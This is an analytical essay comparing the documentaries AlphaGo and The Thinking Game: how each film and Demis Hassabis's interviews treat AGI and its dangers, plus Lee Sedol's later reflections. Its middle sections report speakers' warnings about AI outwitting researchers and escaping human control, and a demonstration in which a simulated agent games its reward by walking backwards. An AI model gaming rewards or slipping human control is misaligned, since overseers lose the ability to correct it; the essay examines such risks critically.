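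The Verge's *How will we face being defeated by machines?*, published in October 2017, made the fullest argument. Its reviewer found the emotions honest and the music manipulative. The moral of the ending, to keep fighting and learn something, was acceptable to the reviewer in Lee's case but seemed "a little limited" for AI more widely. Lee had one opponent, fixed rules and a clear result, whereas most people will meet AI as a rating they can't appeal or a decision that nobody explains. The reviewer's complaint was about jobs, news feeds and addictive apps, which were already affecting people when the film came out, rather than loss of control. The review dismissed the idea of AI seizing nuclear codes any time soon.

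Kohs could fairly reply that he made a film about a match, and that such a film doesn't have to assess the future of AI. The story that came out of the five games was about Lee, Fan and some anxious programmers. A long discussion of AI policy would have interrupted it, and the program itself could do no harm beyond hurting people's pride.

AlphaGo includes talk of general AI, an Apollo program for intelligence and breakthroughs in medicine, and it closes with a hope about "all of us". Its hopes for AI therefore extend far beyond the match, while its worries get under two minutes and end in reassurance. The film would be easier to defend as a sports documentary if it had left out both the hopes and the worries.

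### What Lee said afterwards

Lee, then 36, submitted his retirement letter on 19 November 2019, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol retirement reported worldwide* (2019). He told South Korea's Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player in the world, there was now "an entity that cannot be defeated". By then AlphaGo had beaten other leading players, including Ke Jie of China in 2017. CNN (2019) reported that Lee thought he had probably won his one game against AlphaGo because of a bug in the program. On Korean television in June 2020 he attributed the win to luck, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*. He may have been modest, but both explanations differ from the film's account, in which playing AlphaGo had broadened his game.

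In the film's last minutes, Lee Sedol has just found his reason to play, but in later interviews he describes what he lost. He told the New York Times in 2024 that people once felt awe at originality and that much of that has vanished since AI arrived, remarks The Asia Business Daily carried in Korea. *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력* (Yeon, 2026), an August interview for a Korean business newspaper, contains his fullest explanation. He said he had learned Go as an art, which should have no right answers, and that players now study with what amounts to an answer sheet. With a laugh, he called himself the first person to lose his job to AI. He had wanted to show others new directions in the game, and being a professional lost its meaning for him once he had to follow a machine's lead instead.

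Lee Se-dol told Yeon that he would of course play the match again, that being AlphaGo's first great opponent was an honor, and that his only regret was preparing so poorly. He has since taught at a university and designed board games. In October 2026 the Korean broadcaster KBS presented *Unemployed Lee Se-dol*, a five-part reality series in which he washes the windows of tall buildings and delivers yogurt drinks, jobs that AI can't yet do (Lee Yoon-seo (2026), in *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo*).

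Lee also supports part of the film's closing claim. In September 2026 he said Go has shown that human ability rises quickly when people study and understand AI, and he compared the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo, widely considered the best player today, to that between heaven and earth (Jang (2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*). Two months earlier he had said that the best players make the best use of AI, so the gap between them and everyone else has grown, according to Seoul Shinmun's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026). If he is right, AI has expanded what human players can do, but mostly for those who were already at the top.

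Kohs finished the film two years before Lee retired, so it could not have covered his retirement. DeepMind had more choice about how it told the story later. In 2019 an exhibition at the Barbican in London quoted Hassabis on move 37 as a possible first glimpse of "a bright and bold future" and Fan on the dawn of a new era for Go, but it did not quote Lee. Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* reproduces the exhibition with stills from the film. The free version of the film went up on YouTube on 13 March 2020, less than four months after Lee retired, and its description introduces him as a champion with 18 world titles who wants a style of his own.

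## Did Hassabis speak differently in interviews at the time of AlphaGo?

Hassabis mostly did not speak differently in interviews at the time. In the weeks around the Seoul match, he said less to outside audiences about the dangers of AI than the film includes. He went somewhat further at other times, speaking of misuse in 2015, before Kohs's crew started work, and of controlling AI systems in 2018, after the film was finished.

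The outside records closest to the filming are a lecture and an interview. Hassabis gave the lecture at the University of Oxford two weeks before the match. He chose what to talk about, but the university published the recording. Its machine transcript ends as he thanks the audience, so it omits the questions he had said he would take. The interview took place in Seoul on the morning after the first game. Byford asked him about thirty questions for The Verge and published the exchange at length, "lightly edited for clarity", in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*. Byford chose the questions, but the match was Google's event, and a Google representative was there when Hassabis arrived.

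Two news reports add remarks by Hassabis from before and after the filming. The BBC's *Google's Demis Hassabis* (2015) includes his response to warnings about AI from Elon Musk, an investor in DeepMind, and the physicist Stephen Hawking. AFP's *DeepMind boss admits 'risks' of AI amidst benefits* (2018) covers a question-and-answer session during a screening of *AlphaGo* at University College London, where he had earned his doctorate. Journalists chose which of his words to quote in both reports.

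In 2019 DeepMind commissioned a podcast series from the production company Whistledown. The last record is the series' final episode, DeepMind's *Demis Hassabis*, a long interview by the mathematician Hannah Fry with a full transcript. The episode notes describe it as explaining why AI keeps Hassabis up at night. The interview is slightly late for a comparison with *AlphaGo*, but it can be used to test the assumption that a company's own productions always include less about risk.

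In the table, a dash means that there is no quotation to compare.

| Record | What is AGI for? | When may it come? | What could go wrong? | Who should oversee it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AlphaGo* (2017) | To "help society solve all sorts of other problems" | No date; present AI is "very nascent" | Developers "might miss that threshold" into danger (speaker unnamed) | A "working group" of large companies |
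| BBC (2015) | — | Nothing to worry about for "decades" | Misuse "could do harm" | Open debate, including academic institutes |
| University of Oxford (February 2016) | To "solve everything else" | Human level is "decades away" | No particular danger named | Nobody named; "start the debate now" |
| Byford (March 2016) | "AI-assisted science", health care, phone assistants | No date for AGI; better phones in "two to three years" | Not asked and not raised | Not asked and not raised |
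| AFP (March 2018) | To "accelerate scientific discovery" | — | "how to control these systems" | "we as a society" |
| DeepMind podcast (2019) | Clean energy, medicine, science | Key abilities are "nowhere near yet" | Badly specified goals and values; "bad actors" | Scientists, regulators and wider society |

### The lecture behind the film's opening

Kohs very probably used the Oxford lecture, or another delivery of the same talk, in the first minutes of *AlphaGo*. Hassabis's account of the Breakout program in Coconote's transcript of the film matches the lecture almost sentence for sentence, including the joke that the researchers were amazing AI developers but not so good at Breakout. The lines that introduce Go also match, though they come straight after Breakout in the film and several minutes later in the lecture.

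This allows a rare comparison between what Hassabis said and what an editor kept. Most of the cuts only save time, but one removes a qualification. Hassabis told the Oxford audience that games were the perfect platform for testing AI "if used correctly", and the film leaves out those three words. He went on to explain that a program inside a game could be given information it could not have sensed for itself, and its developers would then mistake cheating for progress. Few viewers would have noticed the cut, but without this warning about how researchers can fool themselves, his claim sounds more confident in the film.

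The lecture contains very little about danger that Kohs could have cut. Hassabis spoke for about 51 minutes and spent about thirteen seconds on ethics, near the end, which is less than half of one percent of the talk, compared with about 2 percent of the film. He said that people must use AI ethically and responsibly, like any powerful technology, and that the debate should start now even though human-level AGI was decades away. He may have said more in reply to questions. But if Kohs worked from this lecture, he left out those thirteen seconds and included a much longer passage on ethics from several other speakers, which an editor trying to keep danger out of the film would be unlikely to do.

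### What AGI was for, and how far off it seemed

Hassabis gave much the same account of his purpose for years. In an early interview with Technology Review, reported in IBTimes UK's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis aims to create 'artificial intelligence scientists'*, he said he hoped for AI that would form and test hypotheses about disease. At Oxford he argued that climate, disease and the economy had become so complex that even an Einstein might not master them in a lifetime. He told Byford he would like an AI to help find a new particle in the data stored at CERN, the European physics laboratory. In 2018 he told the writer Martin Ford that games were "just our training domain". The film represents his hopes for science and medicine fairly, and its wording is more modest than the usual form of DeepMind's mission. That version, which he gave at Oxford and The Times Magazine printed in 2018,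 was to solve intelligence and then use that to solve everything else.

He also made a bolder argument at Oxford than any in the film. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. He said that if researchers could make this work perfectly, it would be enough for human-level intelligence, because the human brain learns that way. He cited 1990s studies of monkeys in which dopamine neurons carried out a form of it. But such studies show only that brains use reinforcement learning, and a brain may need much else. Later in the lecture he called reinforcement learning a "component" of general AI, which the evidence supports better, and he used the same word with Fry in 2019.

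The film and the interviews of that month differ most clearly on business. When Byford asked about products, Hassabis talked readily about health software for Britain's National Health Service, household robots and phone assistants, which he described as very core to Google's future. He said DeepMind was already working on "a lot of internal Google product things", although Google gave it a fairly free rein in research. At Oxford, he also promised announcements on health care, robotics and assistants. None of this is in *AlphaGo*, which presents DeepMind as a research lab with a mission and never mentions Google's commercial plans. The film left these plans out because they had no place in a story about Lee Sedol, not to keep them secret, since Hassabis was discussing them openly.

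At Oxford, Hassabis used "AGI" for a way of building AI in which one system learns many tasks from raw data, as opposed to programs written for a single job. He even called DeepMind's Atari player a general AI within the limits of Atari games. It was *human-level* AGI that he placed decades away. The lab's next target, he said, was roughly the intelligence of a rat, and its programs were learning to find their way through mazes and collect apples.

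He still sounded patient three years later. He told Fry that he was waiting for an AI to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, to converse naturally and to learn abstract concepts, and that the field was nowhere near any of these. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three years after that. His forecasts now look much too long, but they make his calm in 2016 easier to believe, because someone who expects human-level AI in several decades has little reason to sound alarmed about a program that plays Go.

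### What he said about danger

In 2015 Hassabis told the BBC that the concerns about AI were "valid". He wanted people to debate them decades before the technology had any real power, because the answers needed to be in place well before then. Nobody sets that condition when discussing risk in the film. Nobody on screen says what the people thinking about the problem must work out, or by when.

Hassabis's remarks at University College London come closer to addressing loss of control. He listed difficult questions that "we're going to have to answer", among them how to control these systems and what values people want in them. He said that there were risks, and that good or bad outcomes would depend on how society decided to deploy the technology. His audience had come to see the film, which barely touches on the problem of control. He spoke almost a year after the premiere, so Kohs could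 not have cut these remarks from the film. Hassabis may have said something similar on camera in 2016, but nothing in the Oxford lecture or the Verge interview suggests that he did.

Byford ended the interview by asking how humans, robots and AIs would interact in the distant future, and mentioned that people's heads go to "pretty wild sci-fi places". Hassabis could have used the question to warn the public about AI, but he said he didn't think much about robotics and talked about research assistants that would do scientists' drudgery.

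Hassabis was willing to discuss the subject outside the film. In January 2017, three months before the premiere, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, held a conference in California. The schedule published in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists him for a talk on creating human-level AI and for two panels. On one panel, he was to discuss what would probably happen if people succeeded in building human-level AGI, alongside Musk, Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The schedule does not record his answers, and the organizers posted videos only with each speaker's approval, so he had some control over what the public saw here too. But his place on the panel shows that he took the question seriously enough to debate it with some of the people most worried about it, which viewers would not have guessed from his part in *AlphaGo*.

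The film is much more candid than the interviews about a known fault in AlphaGo. Hassabis told Byford that the match was still about 50–50 and that anything could happen, but he did not mention the fault, which his team had been unable to fix. He had a good reason, since Lee could have read the interview before the second game. Kohs could film the engineers worrying about the fault because nobody would see the footage until long after the match. The authorized film therefore gave the public information that an independent journalist could not get on the day.

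### The podcast that DeepMind paid for

The promise in the podcast's notes is misleading. Hassabis does tell Fry that he can "barely sleep", but the reason is curiosity. He is fascinated and troubled by questions such as how the universe began and what consciousness is, and he is building AI to try to answer them.

Hassabis discusses danger earlier in the episode, and what he says is more substantial than anything in the film or the outside records of 2015 to 2018 compared here. His two answers on the subject together run to about 560 words, roughly twice the length of the film's whole passage on risk. In the first, he raises the technical problem of making sure that AGI does exactly what people want. He asks how developers should specify its goals and program in human values, and credits these worries to people like Bostrom. He says that his co-founder Shane Legg led a safety team working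 on them, and that a lot more work was needed.

Fry then objects that however careful DeepMind is, it can't stop someone else from "mucking it up for everyone". Hassabis replies that DeepMind had ruled out military and surveillance work, but concedes that bad actors could use algorithms it had published in ways it would never have agreed to. He suggests regulation, and mathematical proofs of how to limit what a system can do. He also describes a project to study artificial neural networks by watching which parts become active during a task, somewhat as neuroscientists do with brain scanners. And he wonders whether researchers should keep sharing results freely when some could be dangerous.

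That last doubt conflicts with something he had said earlier in the episode, though Fry did not point this out. When Fry asked whether publishing gave away DeepMind's advantage, he answered that the lab had always published everything and that its best protection was to keep innovating faster than its competitors. Innovating faster may protect a company from its rivals, but it does not prevent misuse, because a criminal or a government can do harm with an older algorithm.

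Hassabis's model for oversight was biology, where scientists, regulators and the public had spent decades working out rules for research on viruses and gene editing. This model is more demanding than the film's working group of companies. But his own worry about publishing exposes a weakness in the comparison, because anyone can copy a published algorithm, while research on a dangerous virus requires samples, equipment and a building that inspectors can visit.

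Hassabis also argued that DeepMind had to stay in the technical lead to have "a seat at the table" on ethics, since nobody would listen to a group that was behind. The argument has some merit, because a leading lab can show that careful practice is compatible with good results. But any ambitious lab can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, they will all go faster. Hassabis had also just given a counterexample when he named Bostrom, who had no frontier lab, as someone whose worries DeepMind's own safety team was working on.

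Fry was a livelier interviewer than one might expect on a commissioned podcast, though she ended by saying that after twelve months around the lab she would join Hassabis in being optimistic. Her podcast shows that a company-funded record may contain more about risk than an independent one.

### Whether control explains the difference

In this small group of records, how much Hassabis says about danger is explained much better by the format and the questions than by who controlled the result. He says nothing about it in the independent Verge interview, some in the authorized film, and the most in the house-made podcast. Fry was finishing a series on the big questions about AI and asked him directly about its hazards. Byford was writing for readers who wanted to know about the match, games and phones, and Kohs was filming a match. News agencies look for a headline, and AFP got one from the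 word "risks", although Hassabis had also predicted that AI would be one of the most beneficial technologies ever.

Control over the edit could still have affected the tone, by ensuring that a reassurance accompanied each danger. The film does pair them, but Hassabis did the same where DeepMind had no say over the edit. He called concerns valid but added that there were "decades" to prepare, and he told an audience at University College London that DeepMind kept ethical questions at the forefront. He talked about risk this way in those years, so Kohs did not have to create the pattern in the edit.

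For 2016, *AlphaGo* is a fair record of Hassabis's public position on AI risk, and if anything a fuller one than he was giving elsewhere that month. The film leaves out his forecast that AGI was decades away, his condition that the answers be ready in advance, and the commercial uses he described to Byford. This comparison covers only a few of his many interviews, and a more combative one might change the conclusion. Neither Byford nor Fry, in their long interviews, asked him what DeepMind would do if it was ready to build AGI before its safety team had finished.

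## What does The Thinking Game say about AGI and its dangers?

People in *The Thinking Game* talk about AGI by name from the third minute to the last, and they say far more about its dangers than anyone does in *AlphaGo*. Most of the discussion of danger is in two passages, from 34:14 to 37:49 and from 1:04:32 to 1:07:07. Together they last a little over six minutes, or about 7 percent of the film, compared with about 2 percent for the passage on risk in *AlphaGo*. DeepMind's people say a fair amount in response to the fear that AI will be misused, but very little in response to the fear that nobody will be able to control it.

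### A life's goal

The film opens with someone chatting to Alpha, a talking assistant, which mistakes a squash racket for a badminton racket. News presenters then speak of alarm and an "AI arms race". At 2:12 Hassabis says his "whole life goal" is to solve AGI and, on the way, to use AI on the world's most complex scientific problems. He thinks it is bigger than the internet or mobile phones, and more like the arrival of electricity or fire.

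In 2016 Hassabis had put these aims in a different order. DeepMind would solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, so the benefits would follow AGI. In *The Thinking Game* they come "on the way" to it. The new order suits a film finished in 2024, when DeepMind had solved a famous problem in biology but had not built AGI. Hassabis may not have changed his mind, since he had talked about AI-assisted science for years. But the wording prepares the audience to see a program that predicts protein shapes as the first part of AGI to arrive.

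The Thinking Game's brief mention of the first global AI safety summit mainly makes Hassabis's moment feel historic. At 2:45 a newsreader announces the summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The newsreader says world leaders will look at the risks of the technology "and also", but the clip ends mid-sentence. One voice calls this a critical moment for all humanity, another speaks of feeling on the cusp of incredible things, and a third thinks AGI is pretty close. The line "This is the moment I've been living my whole life for" follows, and it returns at the very end of the film. The summit gets about ten seconds and nobody mentions it again, so a viewer learns that governments were worried enough to meet, but not what worried them or what they agreed.

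The film's account of DeepMind's early years is funnier. Hassabis and Shane Legg met as neuroscience researchers, when "AI" was almost an embarrassing word in universities, and felt like "the keepers of a secret" (4:37). DeepMind worked in secret for its first two years, with no website and an undisclosed address. One job candidate told people at home where the interview was, in case it was a kidnapping. An investor's question about the product is called "so prosaic". Elon Musk appears as a new backer who wants to die on Mars and had barely thought about AI until he talked with Hassabis. The film never mentions Musk's later fears about AI, which the BBC had put to Hassabis in 2015. The founders thought that success would be the biggest thing ever, yet no one on screen asks whether a few people should pursue something that large in secret.

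The speakers use "AGI" to mean very different things. At 12:36 one of them calls the program that learned some fifty Atari games the first thing that could count as a general intelligence. By 1:00:00 full AGI means a system that can do any cognitive task a person can, perhaps on a far greater scale. Asking people to imagine what a superintelligent system would produce is compared to asking a gorilla to imagine Einstein's work. Another speaker admits it is hard to know what anyone means by the term. These differences matter to the discussion of danger because the Atari program was harmless, and a viewer who accepts it as a general intelligence may expect the next one to be a larger version of the same thing.

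Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also change during the film. At 55:40, visiting the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, Hassabis estimates that AGI needs about a dozen more big breakthroughs and hopes to see it in his lifetime. He then describes the first AlphaFold's contest as last year's work, which dates the visit to 2019. An hour into the film, there is a remark that AGI might come "on my watch", and a speaker says that it is arriving much sooner than even the people at DeepMind had thought 18 or 24 months before. These remarks are useful evidence of how expectations inside the lab changed, although the dialogue seldom gives a date.

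### No time to waste

Hassabis says he sold DeepMind to Google to save time. DeepMind was short of computing power, and he realized that Google's would greatly speed up progress toward AGI. The investors did not want to sell, and he thinks the company would have sold for far more later. But he says there was "no time to waste" (14:28), and asks how many billions anyone would trade for another five years of life to do the work.

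His reason for the sale is believable, since he gave up money to act on it. He wants to save his own time, but other people might want that time to prepare. At 1:00:33 a speaker says the real worry is AGI "coming faster than we can really prepare for", but nobody connects that remark to the reason for the sale.

He also says the sale left DeepMind free to do pure research in London and "not deal with products". That was only partly true even in 2016, when he told Byford that the lab was working on many internal Google products.

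The film then retells the match with Lee Sedol in about four minutes, leaves out the grief that fills *AlphaGo*, and moves on to Ke Jie, the Chinese player who lost to the program in 2017. A speaker from Google remembers asking when AlphaGo would stop improving and Hassabis answering, "when we beat the Chinese guy". The speaker is probably Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, whom Stimpson lists among the people in the film. According to this account, the Chinese government ordered the broadcast cut at a critical moment of the first game, when Ke was doing badly. A voice calls the match China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into spending heavily on science in the 1950s, and says that it launched an AI space race. Someone adds that it is easier to land on the Moon if somebody else has already done it. The conclusion comes at 20:32: "It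 is going to matter who builds AI, and how it gets built."

That passage lasts about a minute and gives too little support for its claim about cause and effect. China published a national AI plan in July 2017, two months after the match, but a government could hardly have developed such a plan from scratch in that time. The match may have added urgency to work already under way.

If the speakers are right, though, DeepMind's own publicity helped start the race that made it matter who built AI first. In the film, the race becomes a reason for DeepMind to continue. At 1:06:21, a speaker says that AGI is coming "whether we do it here at DeepMind or not". But a lab that could start a race with one match must have some influence on how soon AGI arrives. Perhaps it can speed the field up but can't stop it. Even then, it could hold fewer matches or publish less, which nobody in the film considers.

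### Weapons, power and a game of StarCraft

The main passage on danger is set during a game of StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time without seeing what the opponent is doing. DeepMind trained its program, AlphaStar, to predict what a human would do in a given situation, much as a language model predicts the next word. At first it lost to a weak amateur on the team. Within weeks it had improved enough to beat the lab's best player, and then it beat professionals. In January 2019 DeepMind staged a live exhibition game against a Polish professional known as MaNa. A presenter says at 33:19 that AlphaStar had won all ten of its games against professionals so far.

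At 34:14 someone at DeepMind says that the team must be careful, because many of them grew up with games and see pure fun where the public might see something militaristic. After this concern about how the work looks, Kohs cuts between the battle and people who worry about what AI could do.

| Time | Warning | Type of danger | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34:32 | Nobody can look at gunpowder and make only firecrackers | Misuse | Technology is "neutral in itself" (36:00) |
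| 34:43 | Armed forces will use AI, so societies must control it | Misuse | Google's promise on military use; autonomous weapons are a bad idea (35:53 to 36:17) |
| 35:01 | Wars too fast for humans to follow, and stronger surveillance | Misuse | The same promise, which also covers surveillance; nothing about speed |
| 35:12 | How can people keep power forever over something much more powerful than they are? | Loss of control | None |
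| After 35:19 | AI could outwit researchers and subdue humanity, and people must get it right the first time | Loss of control | Technology can do terrible or wonderful things (35:43) |
| 36:24 | Hassabis resembles Oppenheimer | Either | Scientists should study new technology "in controlled conditions first" (37:09) |

The wording of the warnings after 35:19 comes from Video Highlight's machine-made summary of the YouTube version, so it is approximate.

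Hassabis answers the warnings about misuse when an interviewer reminds him that he got Google to promise not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes or surveillance. Hassabis says that society, companies and governments decide whether a technology turns out good or bad, and that autonomous weapons are "just a very bad idea". The promise was a real constraint when Google bought DeepMind.

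Hassabis's claim that technology is neutral is weaker, and the person who mentioned gunpowder has already disputed it, saying that all technologies "inherently point into certain directions". That speaker has the better argument, because a system that can watch a million cameras at once makes mass surveillance cheap and therefore more likely, whatever its inventors hoped for. Kohs deserves credit for including the objection, but he put it almost a minute and a half before Hassabis's claim, so Hassabis seems to have the last word without having to answer it.

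Nobody answers the question at 35:12. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has asked a similar one in his talks and writing, so the voice is probably his. The next reply is about good and bad uses. Saying that a technology is neutral and that everything depends on its user assumes that the user is in charge, which is what the question puts in doubt. If a system is much more powerful than the people who run it, their good intentions may not determine what it does.

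The film comes nearest to an answer at 37:09, when a speaker who is very probably Hassabis recommends studying new technology in controlled conditions. This is sensible advice, and the StarCraft match is a small example of it, because a program that fights only inside a game can't hurt anyone. But such a test doesn't show how a more capable system will behave outside it, and the speaker doesn't say what DeepMind would do if the results were bad.

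Kohs set the film's hardest question about control during the one game that AlphaStar lost, and the loss helps to reassure the audience. For a few seconds the editing is ominous. Between two sentences about Oppenheimer, a commentator asks where AlphaStar is and can't see its units anywhere. Then, at 37:16, MaNa wins. The audience has just heard about machines more powerful than people, and now it watches a person beat a machine. A member of the team calls the result "a fair representation of where we are". By then AlphaStar's record against professionals was ten wins and one loss. Kohs didn't invent the result, and a live upset makes better television than an eleventh straight win. As the team congratulates MaNa, a voice says that "move fast and break things" is exactly how not to build this technology, because it is too risky to break things and fix them afterwards.

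### From Apollo to the Manhattan Project

Hassabis compares DeepMind to the Apollo program in *AlphaGo*, but speakers in *The Thinking Game* twice compare it to the Manhattan Project, with different meanings. At 8:02 someone at DeepMind says that "we collected this Manhattan Project" to solve AI, meaning that the lab had brought together remarkable people. At 36:24 an outsider uses the comparison as a warning. The outsider says that what DeepMind is creating "does seem like the Manhattan Project", and that Hassabis and Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, are alike in releasing a new force upon humanity.

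Dated sources give little support to the idea that Hassabis became more somber between 2016 and 2024, although a viewer of both films might conclude that he did. He often used the Apollo comparison in the earlier years. IBTimes UK quotes him describing an "Apollo Programme mission for AI" at a Google event, when DeepMind had just over 100 research scientists. The Royal Television Society's *Will smart machines out-create us?* reports that he made the same comparison in a lecture when he was 39, between the summers of 2015 and 2016. He used it again at the University of Oxford in February 2016. But a Guardian profile from that same month, quoted in a blog post dated 22 February, *DeepMind and Demis Hassabis* (2016), had him comparing DeepMind to both the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project. The profile paraphrases him, and the comparison concerned the scale of the ambition and the quality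 of the scientists.

Hassabis was therefore using both comparisons before the match in Seoul. Only the Apollo comparison appears in the first film, while the Manhattan Project appears in the second. When Hassabis later asked Kohs how to document a turning point like the Manhattan Project, he also treated it as a great scientific effort. The darker meaning comes from the outsider at 36:24, whom Kohs chose to include. Kohs may also have been thinking of Christopher Nolan's *Oppenheimer*, which came out in July 2023, while he was still working on the film. After that, any audience would know what the Manhattan Project implied.

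*The Thinking Game* still refers to space. Besides Sputnik and the remark about landing on the Moon, it includes a joke, made after AlphaFold's first contest, that having the tallest ladder doesn't help if you want to get to the Moon. Kohs uses the space references to convey ambition and rivalry, and Oppenheimer to convey guilt.

At 36:48 Hassabis, if the voice is his, accepts the comparison. He says that Oppenheimer and other leaders got caught up in the excitement of finding out whether the thing was possible, and did not think carefully or early enough about the morals of it. This is candid, since he could have objected that DeepMind was not trying to build a weapon. But his history is incomplete. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and about seventy colleagues petitioned the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had first had a public chance to surrender. Those scientists had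 thought about the morals in time, but others made the decision, and the United States bombed Hiroshima less than three weeks later. For an AI lab, the equivalent questions are who can order a halt and whether the owner would obey, but the speaker talks only about how scientists should think and work.

### Rewards, goals and an email from aliens

The film briefly shows why control is difficult, and everyone laughs at the demonstration. At 28:30, researchers use reinforcement learning to teach a simulated humanoid to stand up, giving it more points as its center of gravity rises. It ends up walking backwards, "still a bit drunk", because that is enough to get a very good score. In another experiment, researchers reward a simulated figure for moving forward over obstacles. It flails its way through, and a researcher points out that nobody trained it to carry a glass of water without spilling.

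Both programs did what the researchers rewarded, but the results were not quite what anyone would have pictured. That gap is funny in a cartoon figure, but in a system running something important, anything its designers forgot to include in the score could matter. At 1:04:39 a speaker raises this problem in general terms, saying that anyone building such a system would have to consider its top-level goal. If the goal is to keep humans happy, the speaker asks, "which set of humans?" and what does happiness mean? The drunken walker would have illustrated the problem well, but it appears 35 minutes earlier and nobody in the film refers back to it.

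The questions start the film's second passage on danger, which lasts two and a half minutes. One speaker says that technology always embeds its makers' values. Another asks why researchers make AI systems seem so human, when that exploits a human weakness. Speakers also worry about workers who lose their jobs, about who will decide what is allowed, and about disinformation and psychological manipulation getting "much, much worse". One speaker says that AGI will need global coordination and that humanity seems to be getting worse at that. A speaker says twice, "It worries me".

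At 1:05:42 protesters chant "Pause AI!" for about a second. Pause AI is a campaign that wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems, largely for fear that people will lose control of them. Kohs puts the chant between two sentences about people losing work to technology, so most viewers would take it for a protest about jobs. No protester explains the demand. The film's only argument against stopping, that AGI will come with or without DeepMind, follows less than a minute later.

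The passage ends with its strongest warning, beginning at 1:06:45. The speaker says that if an email announced that a superior alien civilization was on its way to Earth, governments would hold emergency meetings and rush to prepare. The speaker concludes that the arrival of AGI will be the most important moment humanity has ever faced. Russell has used the same thought experiment in his own work, so he may well be the speaker here too.

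The email analogy implies that governments are not responding to AGI as they would to news that aliens were coming. A fair objection is that aliens would arrive with their own purposes, while people are building AGI and can shape its goals. But that helps only if they know how, and the questions about happiness a minute or two earlier suggest that they don't. The film's opening also shows ten seconds of world leaders at the Bletchley Park summit, so governments had at least begun to meet. Returning to that summit here would have let the audience judge whether it amounted to an emergency response.

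### AlphaFold as an answer

At 1:07:14, seven seconds after the warning about aliens, Hassabis says that his dream was to create technologies useful to humanity on the way to AGI, and "that's what I wanted with AlphaFold". He says he will not give up until DeepMind has solved protein folding, and that the team must "go as fast as possible from here". The rest of the film is mostly about how DeepMind succeeded. No one says that AlphaFold shows AGI will be safe, but its place in the film makes it a reply to everything just before it.

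Kohs begins preparing this reply in the first half hour. At about twelve, Hassabis resigned a chess game in Liechtenstein that he could have drawn, after about ten hours, and his opponent laughed at him. He looked around the hall at about 300 players and thought that their combined brain power might be able to cure cancer. At Cambridge, his friend Tim Stevens talked about protein folding almost religiously. By the time DeepMind takes up protein folding, it looks like the purpose of Hassabis's whole life.

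The film tells the story of the work well, and much of it is unflattering to DeepMind. The researchers first tried Foldit, a game in which people bend a model of a protein to raise their score, and found that even the world's best player could not have solved protein folding that way. A Go program could generate unlimited data by playing against itself, but for proteins the team had only the structures that laboratories had measured over half a century. They tried their usual methods and found, in a phrase from the film, that "the problem laughs at you". In the 2018 CASP contest, AlphaFold was the most accurate system on 25 of the 43 hardest proteins and beat the runner-up by nearly 50 percent, but biologists still could not use the results. One member of the team says they were the best in the world at a problem the world was not good at, and Hassabis wonders whether he was wrong to try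 it so soon.

A smaller "strike team" under John Jumper then rebuilt the system to include more knowledge of biology. The members went home during the pandemic, and one of them worked past midnight on ORF8, a coronavirus protein that dampens the immune system, until her husband told her to go to bed. Late in 2020, as colleagues held glasses up to their laptops, Jumper read out an email from John Moult, of the contest, saying that they had done amazingly well.

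The film's strongest support for DeepMind's mission comes at about 1:15:00, when the team is discussing a service to which scientists could submit proteins one at a time. Someone mentions that the system could predict structures for every known sequence in a month, and another voice, surely Hassabis's, asks why they don't just do that and give the results to everyone. A speaker later calls the 200 million predicted structures "gifts to humanity".

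These scenes are good evidence of what Hassabis wanted to do with a valuable result, because he could have sold access to the structures and chose to give them away. Most companies in that position would have charged, though a skeptic could answer that free release also won DeepMind prestige and that Google could afford it. AlphaFold therefore counts somewhat in DeepMind's favor on the question of misuse by the lab itself, but it is weaker evidence about misuse by others. In 2019 Hassabis had wondered aloud to Hannah Fry whether researchers should keep sharing results freely when some could be dangerous. This scene shows only enthusiasm, and nobody in it asks whether anyone could do harm with the predictions, though the answer may well have been no.

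AlphaFold isn't a small AGI, and it provides no evidence about loss of control. It predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. It doesn't pursue goals in the outside world and can't resist its users, so a lab could build a hundred such systems without learning whether it could control an AI more capable than its own staff. AlphaFold's success does show that DeepMind can solve hard problems quickly, which might worry someone who fears that AGI will come too soon.

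The last minutes return to AGI as if it and AlphaFold were one subject. A speaker guesses that every future achievement in biology and chemistry will be connected "in some way" with AlphaFold, which is an extravagant claim even with that qualifier. At 1:17:39 Hassabis says everyone now realizes what he and Legg have known for more than 20 years, that AI will be the most important thing humanity ever invents. Someone compares AI's progress to a boulder that "we've kicked off" down a hill. Whoever pushes a boulder down a hill can no longer control it, but the speaker seems to mean only that AI is advancing fast.

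Alpha then comes back, recommends a chess opening, and warns that a sculpture made of pencils will fall apart if anyone moves one. The questioner decides to leave it alone, and Alpha agrees that this is probably a good idea. Hassabis says that AGI is on the horizon and that "every moment is vital" for anyone who wants to steward it responsibly, but he does not say what that stewardship would involve.

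### The reviews

The Guardian's reviewer found a flavor of "corporate video" in *The Thinking Game*. That description fits the last quarter hour, in which staff watch the number of AlphaFold users climb from 164 to 100,000 and outside scientists express their gratitude. It fits the middle less well, because there a scientist says "we knew we sucked" and an outsider compares the chief executive to the father of the atomic bomb.

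The most accurate short description of the film comes from The Reviews Hub, which liked it and called it "ultimately a celebratory film" with "muted warnings". The warnings are muted mainly because they are brief. The one about aliens lasts about twenty seconds, and most of the others last less than ten, which is too short for the speaker to give a reason or an example.

The harshest review came from Next Best Picture, which gave the film two out of ten, said it plays like an advertisement and complained that critics of AI get only a few snippets. The critics do appear in snippets, but there are more than a few. The review also says that Hassabis invokes Oppenheimer more than once, as a boast. The outsider is the one who brings up Oppenheimer, and the person who replies, possibly Hassabis, cites him as an example of what to avoid.

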